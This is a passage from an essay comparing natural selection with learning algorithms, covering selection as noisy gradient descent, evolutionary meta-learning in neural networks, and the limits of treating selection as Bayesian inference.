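Stephen Whitelam and colleagues (2021) showed that making small, normally distributed mutations to a neural network, and keeping or rejecting them by this kind of rule, approximates gradient descent with random noise. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, accepts the mathematics but objects that the rule comes from physics. It depends on an "evolutionary temperature", and biologists have no reason to think real populations follow the rule.

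Grimmer starts from population genetics instead. Selection can only use the variation that is available, so a lineage's average trait changes by its variance, V, multiplied by the slope of log fitness:

new average = old average + V × slope + noise

V does the job of the learning rate, the number that sets the size of each step in gradient descent. Mutation keeps adding to V, so anyone who wants to hold it down has to follow a smaller part of the lineage, chosen at random. The average of that part differs by chance from the average of the whole, which is where the noise comes from. Its variance has to be

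noise variance = M − (new V − old V)

where M is the variance that mutation adds in each generation. If M is 0.01 and V stays at 0.10, the noise has a variance of 0.01. If V shrinks to 0.08, the variance of the noise is 0.03. If V grows to 0.11, there is no noise, and V cannot grow any faster than that.

With this noise added, ordinary gradient descent and several more advanced methods become faithful simulations of an evolving lineage. The proof assumes that:

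- reproduction is asexual;
- fitness does not depend on how common other types are;
- mutations are blind and normally distributed, with the same variance in every generation;
- V is small compared with the scale on which the fitness landscape curves;
- nobody uses the slope at the lineage's new position to choose its new V.

Adam, one of the most widely used training methods, needs further changes to match selection because its momentum keeps the weights moving even where the slope is zero. Selection can't do this because it needs differences in fitness to act on. Grimmer's version uses past movement only to strengthen the effect of the current slope.

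Ordinary training doesn't include this noise, so the result does not show that training a model is evolution. The result is also a reason to be careful about inferring what a process is from its equation. Grimmer notes that one could follow single individuals and keep V at zero. Every lineage would then be a random walk, and selection would appear only in how many descendants each lineage had. One could also follow the whole population as a single lineage, with no randomness. Both describe the same evolution, so whether it looks like climbing a hill or wandering at random depends partly on how the modeller divides up the population.

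### Evolution as the starting point of learning

Selection shapes the brain that each animal starts life with, and learning then changes that brain. Computer scientists call a similar arrangement meta-learning. An inner loop trains a model, and an outer loop adjusts the model's starting point so that the next round of training goes better.

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated evolution in small neural networks that learned facts such as that a canary can fly. In each of 4,000 generations, they trained every network for 100 passes through the data and chose the best performers as parents. Children inherited their parents' weights from before training, with small random changes, so they did not directly inherit anything their parents had learned.

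Later generations of networks were no better at the task before training, but they learned it much faster. A network with no evolutionary history needed an average of 1,597 passes to reach the required standard, while one from the last generation needed 148. With 100 networks per generation, evolution used about 40 million passes to save each later network about 1,450. That would not be worthwhile for an engineer with only one network to train, but a species gets the benefit in every individual born.

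The journal *eLife* called the study "useful" but its evidence "incomplete". One reviewer asked how much selection contributed to the results, and wanted a comparison with networks that went through repeated short training and random changes without selection. Another thought the researchers had rediscovered an existing method, and pointed out that in Hinton and Nowlan's earlier simulation, learning had already shaped evolution without being passed directly to offspring. The networks also evolved on the same task they were later tested on. The study therefore shows that selection can prepare a learner for a familiar problem, but not that it can prepare one for a new environment.

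In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer asks what the outer loop would favour if each failure in childhood carried some risk of death. A child's chance of surviving is then the product of its chances at every stage of learning, so the logarithm of that chance is the sum of the logarithms for each stage. Suppose one child has survival chances of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 at three stages, and another has 0.6, 0.95 and 0.999. The second ends up more skilled, but the first is more likely to grow up (71% against 57%). Selection in this model favours a good start as well as fast learning, and the dangers of the environment determine how much should be innate. The sum has the same form as the objective of the meta-learning method MAML++, but it matches fitness only if fitness depends solely on surviving childhood and the risks take this simple form.

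Grimmer also compares the amount of language available to evolution with the amount used to train a language model. A chain of parents and children who heard 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years would have heard 730 billion words, more than the roughly 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) used to train GPT-3. This comparison seems misleading because a model in training can adjust to every token, while 100,000 years is only 5,000 generations of 20 years each. Almost all of what people hear affects selection only through how many children they have.

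### From equal equations to equal kinds

Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, explicitly argues from shared equations that natural selection is Bayesian inference. Campbell's premises are that Bayesian inference is, by definition, any process that involves a Bayesian update, and that many mathematical descriptions of natural selection are equivalent to Bayes' rule.

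The definition is too broad. Suppose that three radioactive isotopes make up 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the unstable atoms in a rock, and that 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 of their atoms survive for a thousand years. The shares of the surviving atoms are then 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42, the same as in the population and the bag of coins, and the growth guarantee also applies. But nobody would call radioactive decay inference or an optimization process. Iacovacci makes the same objection in general terms, noting that many systems grow in proportion to their size and share this equation without being cases of inference.

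Organisms, unlike isotopes, come to fit their surroundings. Selection resembles inference because of this fit, which the equation doesn't include.

Any result that follows from the equation alone applies to every process the equation describes. The growth guarantee and the slow response after a long run of success both hold for populations, forecasters and savings accounts, whether or not evolution and learning are the same kind of process. Other conclusions depend on parts of the process that the equation omits.

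The Bayes form omits where new variants come from. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, whatever its fitness would be, just as a Bayesian can never come to believe a hypothesis that started with zero probability. According to Iacovacci, *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) shows that selection with mutation corresponds to a different calculation, which people use to track a hidden, moving object, such as an aircraft in cloud. They revise their estimate of its position after each radar signal, then spread the estimate out because the aircraft will have moved. Mutation spreads a population out in the same way, but does so even when the environment is not changing.

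Iacovacci prefers to compare evolution to a series of experiments, at least for asexual populations in a constant environment. Each mutant offspring is the treated subject and its parent is the control. If the parent would leave 1 offspring on average and the mutant 1.1, the mutation has an effect of +0.1, and selection tends to keep it. This comparison includes mutation, which the Bayesian form leaves out. But if the same population can be described both as a Bayesian learner and as a series of experiments, neither description is enough to establish what kind of process evolution is.

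The equation also doesn't specify what parents pass on. Midler and Vazquez could have let children inherit their parents' trained weights instead of the untrained ones. The same formula would have related parents' success to their share of the next generation, but learning would have passed directly down the generations, as some of it does in culture.

Sexual reproduction changes what the equation can describe. The multiplicative weights result applies to individual alleles, so it can be exactly correct for them even while recombination keeps breaking up the best combinations of alleles.

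Frequency dependence makes the growth guarantee much less reassuring. As *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) explains, Bayesian inference is a special case of the selection equation, because in selection a type's fitness may depend on the whole population. The chance that a coin lands heads doesn't depend on how many people believe it is coin C, but animals that grab a shared resource lower everyone's fitness as they spread. The guarantee compares the population with how the grabbers actually fared, so the population meets it easily, even though a population of only restrained animals would have done much better. The guarantee leaves out that second comparison because it takes as given the fitnesses that occurred, which would have been different in a different population.
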